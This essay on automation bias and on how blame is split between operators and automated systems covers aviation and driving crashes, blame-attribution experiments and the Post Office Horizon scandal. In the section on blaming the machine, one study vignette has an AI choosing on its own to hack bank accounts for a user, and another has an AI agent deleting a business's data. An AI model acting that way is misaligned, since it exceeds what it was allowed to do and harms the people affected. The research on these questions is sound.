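Drivers make similar mistakes. Ford's BlueCruise steers the car and controls its speed while the driver watches the road, and it has both hands-on and hands-free modes. While developing BlueCruise, Ford ran a trial with a competing system, General Motors' Super Cruise. Jacobs reports in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes* that 80 per cent of participants missed important cues when the system disengaged, and a quarter assumed the car could steer itself if the lane markings disappeared. In Ford's studies in 2019, more than half of the participants pressed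 the wrong buttons or wrongly expected the car to correct a drift out of its lane.

Ford then redesigned the dashboard graphics and reworded the alerts. The company says neither its research nor customer feedback has shown signs of confusion since the 2021 launch, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More*.

### Air France 447 and the sudden handover

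In the plants Bainbridge described, operators who controlled a process manually might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, while someone who takes over from a failing machine may have only seconds to do the same.

On the night of 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The captain was resting and two co-pilots were at the controls. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The flight-control computers also switched to a mode without the Airbus A330's usual protection against stalling, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up.

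The pilot who took over saw unreliable speeds and a series of fault messages while the aircraft rolled from side to side. He raised the nose and kept it high. The aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, slowed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. As the aircraft fell, the measured airspeed dropped so low that the computers rejected the data as invalid, and the warning stopped. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the data became valid again and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard.

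The French investigation bureau, the BEA, faulted the pilot's control inputs and the crew's failure to recognise the stall. It also found that neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude or dealing with unreliable airspeed there. The pilots' control sticks were not connected to each other, so one pilot could not feel the other pulling back.

The substitution test gives a mixed result here. The BEA examined 13 earlier flights on which similar aircraft had lost their airspeed readings. Those crews did not appear to have carried out the memorised procedure either, so omitting it was a common response to a failure that crews hardly ever practised. But they stayed close to their assigned altitude and landed safely, so holding the nose up through a stall warning was unusual, even though the warning later behaved in a way that would have confused almost anyone.

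### Missed problems and wrong advice

A machine can also mislead an operator while it is still working. Automation bias can lead the operator to follow the machine's wrong advice or miss a problem it does not flag. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both kinds of error in an experiment they published in 1999. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes the experiment in detail.

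Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target while responding to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong advice on six others.

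| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave wrong advice | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the problems it did not announce, while students without it missed 3 per cent of them. Aided students followed its wrong advice 65 per cent of the time, and almost a quarter followed it all six times. Skitka gives no separate score for unaided students on those six events, but subtracting their scores on the other events from their total shows that they got almost all of them right.

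On average, the aided students thought the computer's advice was right about 82 per cent of the time, so they did not trust it blindly. It was actually right 94 per cent of the time. Students who felt that the computer had taken over responsibility for the gauges made more errors of both kinds.

Professional pilots made the same sort of error. Aviation Today (2000) describes trials in which the alert system gave a false warning of an engine fire during a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that they could check five other signs of fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine, although they wrote in a questionnaire afterwards that the warning alone would not justify doing so.

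In a second experiment, Skitka and her colleagues tried several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. A second crew member did not reduce either kind of error. Neither displaying the word "Verify" next to each recommendation nor telling students that they must check helped. Teaching them about automation bias reduced the number of times they followed wrong advice from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but not the number of problems they missed. Students in a laboratory have less at stake than professionals, but the result is a reason to doubt that a second reviewer or an on-screen reminder is enough.

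Knowing more about AI does not always protect people from relying on it too much. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. The study compared different people and did not train anyone, but it raises the possibility that a brief introduction to AI makes over-reliance worse.

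Even a longer course may leave people vulnerable to an AI's errors. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o, a large language model. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. These doctors scored about 73 per cent, while those with unaltered suggestions scored about 85 per cent.

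All the doctors had access to AI, so the experiment measured the harm from bad suggestions, not whether doctors do better with AI than without it. Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, so the people checking them have fewer chances to discover that a confident answer can be wrong.

### The Boeing 737 MAX and the four-second assumption

Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX had to counter software, called MCAS, that was acting on false data. MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The software used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time, and Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would recognise the effect and respond within four seconds, using a procedure they already knew for a tail that moved on its own.

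Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a faulty sensor. The captain's control column began to shake, which warns of a stall, and his speed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down. The captain raised it with a switch, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, who made weaker corrections, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

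Another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before. They completed the flight after switching off the motor that moved the tail. But they had a third pilot in the cockpit, who could watch the problem develop while the other two flew.

Before the second crash, Boeing had told airlines to use the switch-off procedure. When a sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on 10 March 2019, the crew switched off the motor. But the engines were still at take-off power, and at that speed the pilots could not move the tail with the hand wheel. They switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people aboard died.

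Some early explanations focused on the pilots. After the first crash, Boeing's public statement highlighted the procedure that the previous day's crew had used. In April 2019 its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said that the pilots had not completely followed procedures in some cases. The next month Sam Graves, a US congressman, said that pilots trained in the United States would have handled the situation.

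The evidence for the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds was poor. The NTSB reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested how pilots responded only to the tail's movement, without the shaking control column and conflicting readings that a failed sensor would also cause. A committee of the US House of Representatives later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic.

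The crews' actions still mattered. In its comments on Ethiopia's final report, the NTSB agreed that MCAS was a cause but maintained that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. That may be right about Flight 302, but Boeing's design was still flawed because it relied on every crew responding well to the fault. After the first crash, the US aviation regulator estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more such crashes over its lifetime.

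### The BlueCruise crashes

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es running BlueCruise in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles within eight days of each other. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) uses data from the cars to reconstruct what the drivers were doing.

The first crash happened in San Antonio, Texas, at 9:48 p.m. on 24 February. The driver was travelling at about 75 miles per hour on a straight, lit motorway and following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. A Honda had stopped in his lane, possibly because its driver was drunk. The Honda was in view for about 12 seconds, and at least some of its lights were probably on. The driver of a car further ahead had just steered around it.

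A camera tracked the Ford driver's gaze, and the system alerted him to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds he looked at the screen three times, for about four seconds in total. In between he looked at the road, but never for more than 0.4 seconds. The system sounded an alert only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer. It therefore classified him as attentive until he hit the Honda and killed its driver.

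The car did not brake either. Ford had designed its adaptive cruise control so that, above 65 miles per hour, it would not slow for stationary vehicles, because the sensors might mistake a bridge or a sign for a car. The owner's manual did not mention this. A separate emergency braking system was switched on, but it did not identify the Honda as a hazard.

The second crash happened in Philadelphia at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March. The Ford was going 72 miles per hour in a roadworks zone with a limit of 45. NTSB investigators estimated the driver's blood alcohol at about twice the legal limit, and she had probably also been using her phone. She hit a parked car whose driver had stopped to help another motorist, and both men died. The gaze data showed her looking ahead for the last five seconds, but a camera image showed what looked like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators had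 someone look at a phone in that position, the system recorded that he was watching the road.

The NTSB named the drivers' failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes and said overreliance on the automation had contributed to their distraction. It also criticised Ford for letting drivers use BlueCruise at excessive speeds and for a monitoring system that was easy to satisfy. It faulted federal regulators for having no performance standard for such monitoring.

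The Philadelphia driver has much less excuse. She was drunk and speeding, and prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence. The case was still pending in March 2026, Newsday reported. The San Antonio driver's behaviour looks more like what Bainbridge would have predicted. He had also looked back at the road after each alert.

A stricter monitor might have helped the San Antonio driver. To earn top marks from Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, a car must detect when a driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds in any 30, and the count resets only when the driver looks at the road for two seconds. The NTSB estimated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash. But he had already received two alerts in that time and gone back to the screen, so a third might not have prevented the crash.

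According to Skores, in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and said it would consider the recommendations seriously. The reply does not address the NTSB's main criticism, that the system could work as designed and still let a driver stop paying attention.

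Ford also told The Wall Street Journal that its technology is safer than unassisted driving if drivers pay attention, and that customers had travelled more than half a billion miles with it. But the NTSB cites several studies in which drivers using partial automation did more unrelated tasks and looked away from the road for longer. In one survey, between 12 and 52 per cent of owners, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving. Some of that difference may reflect who buys which car, but it suggests that design and marketing affect how much attention drivers pay.

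The mileage does not show whether BlueCruise is safer than ordinary driving either. Ford has reported three fatal crashes in which it suspected its automation was engaged, which would be about 0.6 per 100 million miles. That is lower than the rate for all American driving, but hands-free BlueCruise works only on motorway-type roads, which are much safer than average. The count may also be too low. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash when NTSB investigators called a month later.

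### Fewer accidents overall

Automation may cause all these errors and still be worth having. Flying has become far safer as cockpits have become more automated. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) calculated that a passenger's risk of dying fell from one in 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977 to one in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. IATA, the airlines' trade association, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024. Better engines, weather forecasts and training explain some of the improvement, and so do automatic terrain warnings and stall protection.

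In Skitka's simulator, an automated aid improved the students' total score while creating new errors. With the aid, they gave about 11 more correct responses on the events it handled properly and about six fewer on the events it got wrong. At those rates, it would have stopped being useful overall only if it had failed on about 20 per cent of events instead of 12. That assumes the students would have trusted a worse aid just as much, and that every error was equally serious. If the errors caused by the aid's failures had been more than 1.8 times as serious as the errors it prevented, the students would have been better off without it.

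An airline could therefore be right to install such an aid, because it lowers the accident rate, and still be wrong to blame a pilot for missing a problem that the aid did not announce. Pilots without the aid might almost never have made that error, in which case the passengers on that flight would have been safer with an unaided pilot.

On the roads, the benefit seems to depend on which part of the driving is automated. Automatic emergency braking leaves ordinary driving to the driver and acts only when a collision is close. A 2025 study by US carmakers and the federal government found that it prevented about half of the crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead. Waymo's driverless taxis have a low rate of serious-injury crashes and do not rely on a driver to take over. BlueCruise and similar systems do the ordinary driving but depend on the driver in an emergency. The Insurance Institute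 for Highway Safety reported in 2024 finding little evidence that these systems prevent crashes.

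## How the public and the courts divide blame between people and machines

Accident investigators identify causes but leave punishment and damages to the courts. Newspapers can ruin a person's reputation long before a case reaches court. When a person and a machine have both failed, what happens to the person depends on how much of the blame others assign to the machine.

### The moral crumple zone

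A car's crumple zone folds up in a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, by putting the blame on an operator who had little control over it.

Her evidence comes largely from press coverage. Two weeks after the accident at Three Mile Island, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". An Associated Press story opened with the operators' mistakes and mentioned only at the end that the plant's design had made it hard to control. CNN began its story on the final Air France 447 report with the pilots' failure to understand what was happening, and waited until the second half to report that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had started replacing the speed probes.

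Elish distinguishes moral crumple zones from ordinary scapegoating. Somebody has to pick a scapegoat, but the rules that define each job can make an operator a moral crumple zone without anyone intending it. US aviation law makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the autopilot does. Under the certification rules, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the autopilot has still met its standard, so under these rules only the pilot can have failed.

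Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The *New York Times* blamed a "Computer Mistake", not the technicians. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also had no way of seeing that the machine had malfunctioned.

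A few famous accidents and their headlines cannot show how often operators take undeserved blame. Elish also writes about public perception, not law, and her concept does not measure how much blame an operator deserves. For example, the press may have exaggerated the Air France pilots' part in the crash, but the pilots still made a serious mistake that other crews had avoided when faced with the same failure.

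### When the driver and the car both err

Awad, Levine and Bonnefon (2020) tested whether people blame the human more when a human and a machine make the same mistake. Participants read about a car with a main driver and a backup driver, whose job was to correct the main driver's errors. In the most important version, one driver was a person and the other a machine. The main driver kept the car heading towards a pedestrian, the backup did nothing, and the pedestrian died. Participants rated each driver's responsibility out of 100.

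| Study | Participants | Scenario | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short description | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short description | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | Choice between killing one person and killing five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Mock newspaper article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, nationally representative | Mock newspaper article | 2.6 |

Participants blamed the human more than the machine every time, but the difference varied a great deal. In the national sample, which best represents an American jury pool, the person scored about 69 and the machine about 67. Awad and colleagues predict that juries will be too lenient on carmakers, and they suggest that federal regulators set the safety standards instead. A gap of two or three points only weakly supports that prediction.

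A different comparison, from the second study, supports it better. A machine that drove alone and hit the pedestrian scored 75.6, while one that did the same thing under a person's supervision scored 59.5. A carmaker could therefore reduce the blame on its product by adding a supervisor, even one who did nothing. This result comes from one of the online samples that showed the largest effects, so the difference may also be smaller in the general public.

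People may blame a supervisor even if the supervisor had no real chance to act. Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024), in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, found that people like autonomous machines to have a manual mode, even if it costs more and the machine performs better on its own. But when the machine makes a mistake, people blame the person more if the machine had a manual mode, even if the person had no time to use it. ACSH's *The Illusion of Control* describes one of the experiments, in which 454 Americans read about a fully autonomous car that injured a child. If the car had an override, participants saw the person as more of a cause and thought more about what that person could have done differently.

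Similar results come from office work. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked about 1,800 people across four studies to consider a two-member team that processed bank loans. The team had done something wrong, such as discriminating against applicants, and nothing in the story indicated which member was at fault. Participants held a human employee 7 to 14 points more responsible, out of 100, when the other member was an AI system rather than a human. They did so even when they imagined themselves as the employee. This was partly because they thought the AI had less freedom to act independently, though that belief explained less than half of the effect in the study that measured it.

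Advice seems to matter less. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior*, a 2025 experiment, participants judged someone who had followed a recommendation to act selfishly. They assigned the adviser 37.8 out of 100 points of responsibility if the adviser was human and 35.7 if it was an AI. In both cases, the person who made the decision kept most of the responsibility.

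### When people blame the machine

Other experiments find the opposite. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) described to participants an AI system that made money for a user by hacking bank accounts. If the user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. If the user had only asked for money and the AI chose to hack, they rated the AI's blame at 74 and the user's at 50. Adding a developer who had failed to test the system for security risks reduced the blame on the user but barely changed the blame on the AI.

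Awad and colleagues also found that when a person was driving correctly and the machine took over and steered into a pedestrian, participants put most of the blame on the machine. They blamed a human backup driver about as much for doing the same thing.

Differences between the scenarios explain much of the disagreement. When only one party makes the harmful choice, people mostly blame that party, whether it is a person or a machine. They lean towards blaming the person when both have failed or the scenario doesn't state the cause. A follow-up study in *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (2024) found that blame also depended on how much each party seemed obliged and able to prevent the error. A backup driver has an explicit duty to watch the road, while someone who asks an AI to make money may not expect it to rob a bank.

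How researchers ask about blame also affects the answer. Carro and Lagnado's participants rated each party separately, so they could blame both heavily. Nyilasy and colleagues used a single scale running from one team member to the other, so less responsibility for the AI meant more for the person. A jury that divides fault by percentage faces a similar constraint, and it cannot assign any to an AI system because the law does not treat AI systems as persons.

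Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, studied how people reassign an AI's share of the blame when told that it cannot be at fault in law. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as an AI agent deleting a business's data. The jurors first divided fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. About 36 per cent gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told the jurors that an AI could not legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

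One juror first assigned 10 per cent of the blame to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. When the AI was excluded, the juror assigned 25 per cent to the victim, 30 to the company and 45 to the user. If the victim had lost $100,000 and the court deducted the victim's own share, the change would have cut the compensation from $90,000 to $75,000.

In 73 per cent of the responses that had blamed the AI, some of its share moved to the victim or the user. Part of this shift occurs because a juror who scales up the three remaining shares in proportion increases all of them. After allowing for this, Nguyen and colleagues found extra blame on the victim or user in 27 per cent of the responses. Most jurors therefore did not single out the victim or user, but they did not automatically hold the company responsible for its AI either.

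### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. NTSB investigators used data and video from the car to reconstruct the last six seconds before the crash.

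| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | Vasquez looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It detects an object partly in the car's path and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | It recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
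| 1 | Vasquez looks back at the road |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the wheel |

Each time the software changed the classification, it discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay to prevent violent braking after false alarms, and the car gave the driver no warning when the delay began. If hard braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software would not use it to reduce the impact. Uber also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving.

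Uber had also removed a human safeguard. Until autumn 2017, two employees rode in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record how the software behaved. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. It had no safety division, and its managers rarely reviewed the videos of drivers. The managers still caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked the videos of Vasquez.

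Vasquez's phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she was looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving. WSIU's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that, according to her lawyers, the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and she was looking at work messages on another. Either way, she was not watching the road. She would have had a clear view of Herzberg for the full 5.6 seconds, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

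The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the *Arizona State Law Journal*. Prosecutors declined to charge the company. In September 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that once Uber had removed the second employee, a crash was "not a question of if but when". The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road.

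Vasquez had much more control than Elish's term implies, since she could have braked at any moment. But the 18 drivers Uber caught suggest that the problem went beyond one careless employee, and Vasquez was the only person charged with a crime.

She also had no power over the software. After the crash, Uber made changes that nobody outside the company could have made. Its engineers programmed the software to keep track of an object's earlier positions and to allow for people crossing outside crosswalks. They also removed the braking delay and left the Volvo's emergency braking on, and the company put a second person back in the car. Uber told investigators that, by its own estimate, the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact, Fortune (2019) reported.

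### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through a junction at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked SUV that Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside. Benavides died and Angulo was injured.

Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 33 per cent of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to McGee. The jury put the losses at about $129 million. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives Tesla's share of these compensatory damages as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which brought Tesla's total to about $243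 million.

The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that even the name "Autopilot" showed Tesla was willing to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. Tesla blamed McGee, who was overriding the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator. Gadget Review's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case* reports Tesla's argument that carmakers cannot be responsible for reckless drivers. Tesla also objected to the jury hearing about Elon Musk's public claims for Autopilot. Electrek (2026) thought the judge was right to reject this objection, since Tesla had used those claims to sell the feature.

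Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla that July. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would be about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

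The foundation's objection has some force, but a jury can find that one party caused most of the harm and that another behaved worse than its share of the blame suggests. McGee was careless for a few seconds in one car, while Tesla, if the plaintiffs are right, encouraged that carelessness in everyone who bought the feature. The appeal will depend partly on whether the evidence about Tesla's conduct was strong enough to justify punishment.

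### Who pays and who can change the design

How a court divides fault affects whether anyone fixes the problem. Suppose a better driver-monitoring system would cost a carmaker $50 million and prevent $100 million of harm. If juries assign only a third of the fault to the carmaker, the system would save it about $33 million in damages, which is less than the system costs. Drivers would be liable for the other $67 million, but they cannot redesign the car.

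That calculation leaves out punitive damages, as well as regulation and reputation, which also give the carmaker reasons to act. With punitive damages included, Tesla owes about $1.90 for every dollar of harm in the Benavides case. Many crashes never reach a jury, though, so the average cost to a carmaker may still be less than the harm its design causes.

A duty to supervise an automated system can make people liable for what it does without giving them more control over it. A car manufacturer can create this duty with a sentence in the owner's manual, but that sentence gives the driver no extra warning or time to react. It also doesn't prevent the vigilance decrement, the decline in attention during long periods of monitoring. Elish describes a 2015 Tesla proposal under which the driver would approve each automated lane change by operating the turn signal. This would make the driver responsible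 for the manoeuvre, although the company's software would still choose it and carry it out.

A company's liability also depends on whether the supervisor is its employee or its customer. Nguyen and colleagues note that American law generally adds an employee's share of fault to the employer's. Uber could therefore expect to pay for Vasquez's negligence in a civil case, even though she alone faced prosecution. McGee was Tesla's customer, so Tesla was not liable for his two-thirds of the fault. A company that asks its customers to do the supervising can avoid costs it would have to bear if its employees did it.

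Nguyen and colleagues suggest a narrow change to the law that would apply "joint and several liability" to companies that deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. A victim could then collect the full compensation from any one defendant at fault, so it would matter less if jurors shifted the AI's share of the blame to a user who could not pay. But a company only 1 per cent at fault could end up paying almost everything, and the rule would not help victims when jurors shifted the AI's share to them.

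### A driver who accepts the duty

The prosecutor's "one job" argument is a serious one. A driver who turns on a system after being told to supervise it has accepted a duty, and in an emergency nobody else can act. If the manufacturer had to pay for every crash, drivers would have less reason to stay alert, and careful drivers would have to pay more for their cars. Awad and colleagues warn that uncertainty about liability may already be making automated cars more expensive and delaying technology that could save lives.

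The argument for blaming the driver is strong in Vasquez's case. Uber paid her to watch the road, banned phones, and gave its drivers at least three weeks of training that included watching for jaywalkers. The argument is also fairly strong in McGee's case, because any driver should know not to search the floor for a phone at 62 miles per hour. It is weaker when a company's marketing has encouraged drivers to relax, or when the job requires more sustained attention than most people can give.

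Even when the argument succeeds, it justifies blaming the driver but does not excuse the company. Herzberg and Benavides had not agreed to rely on anyone's supervision. Uber and Tesla owed them a reasonably safe design regardless of what the drivers had accepted, especially since both companies had reason to expect some drivers to stop watching.

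## How companies and public bodies explain failures of their own systems

When an automated system fails, the organisation that owns it usually gives the first explanation. The owner holds the logs and employs the staff, so outsiders may be unable to check that explanation for a long time. The owner may also have a strong interest in which explanation people believe.

Blaming a person for a system's failure protects the product. In 2023 a travel article on a Microsoft site recommended the Ottawa Food Bank to tourists and suggested going "on an empty stomach". Microsoft blamed human error and said the text came from "algorithmic techniques with human review", not from an AI system. Truthout's *Blaming Workers for AI Shortcomings* argues that a machine had surely produced the sentence, even if a reviewer missed it. The anonymous reviewer became a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a company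 that sells AI.

Blaming the machine protects the people who chose to use it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal heard the case of Jake Moffatt, a passenger whom Air Canada's chatbot had given wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline denied liability for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, rejected it and ordered the airline to pay.

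The same choice arises when a machine advises and a person formally decides. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, an American health insurer. Patients' families allege that an algorithm called nH Predict denied care that doctors had approved, and that the company knew it was wrong 90 per cent of the time. The company replies that the algorithm was only a guide and that human reviewers made every decision. The case is unresolved. The 90 per cent figure comes from the very few denials that patients appealed, so it may not hold for the rest. UnitedHealth's reply is also incomplete, because the reviewers would have added little if they nearly always followed the algorithm.

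### The Post Office and Horizon

For most of two decades, the British Post Office blamed people for its software's errors. Subpostmasters run local branches as self-employed contractors. From the late 1990s, the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system now associated with the technology company Fujitsu, which recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much money the branch should hold. If a branch held less, the Post Office expected the subpostmaster to make up the shortfall.

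Some of these shortfalls existed only in the software. In 2015 a subpostmistress in Dalmellington, Scotland, was recording an £8,000 cash transfer when her screen seemed to freeze. She kept pressing "enter", and Horizon silently recorded the transfer again each time, which left her accounts £24,000 short. Anyone who looked only at the accounts would have concluded that she had lost or taken the money.

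Many subpostmasters paid such shortfalls out of their savings. Others signed off accounts they knew did not balance, because otherwise they could not open the next day, and this exposed them to charges of false accounting. The Post Office, which owned the software and was the alleged victim, investigated these cases and brought most of the prosecutions itself.

The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from the Post Office's Horizon software, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years. By its count, convictions rose from about eight a year to more than fifty. Other counts are lower, partly because some leave out prosecutions by bodies other than the Post Office. Post Office investigators often could not find out where the money went, though they usually should have been able to if better accounting had exposed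 thefts that had always happened. When hundreds of people with clean records appear to commit the same offence after the same software arrives, a software fault is an obvious possible explanation.

A group of 555 subpostmasters sued the Post Office, and the High Court ruled in December 2019 that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. The Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money trying to stop them proving this, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. A public inquiry under Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its report in July 2025. He found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that Horizon could make errors, while the Post Office maintained the fiction that Horizon's data were always accurate. He also heard evidence that at least 13 people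 may have killed themselves as a result.

Parliament quashed most of the convictions by a special Act in May 2024. In February 2026 Lord Beamish, who had campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the House of Lords that a postmistress in Northumberland, whom the Post Office had prosecuted in 1998, had received the letter overturning her conviction that week. His speech is recorded in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* (2026). The government's benefits department separately prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters with the Post Office's support, and its reviews of those cases were still unfinished in July, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

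### The presumption that a computer works

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal case in England and Wales to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repealing the section. Solicitors Journal reports that the Post Office had argued for the repeal.

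Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a call for evidence on reform, explains that the burden shifts back to the prosecution if the defendant can show that the software may have malfunctioned. But subpostmasters had no access to Fujitsu's records of faults, and the Post Office did not disclose bugs it knew about. In Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer and lawyer, argued that the presumption had in effect reversed the burden of proof in some cases.

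The government put more of the blame on the Post Office's conduct. In its press release *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, the Ministry of Justice attributed the wrongful convictions to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. It added that changing the presumption would not stop a prosecutor from misleading a court. The Northumberland case gives this point some support, since the Post Office brought it while section 69 was still in force. Many subpostmasters also pleaded guilty, so no court tested the evidence against them.

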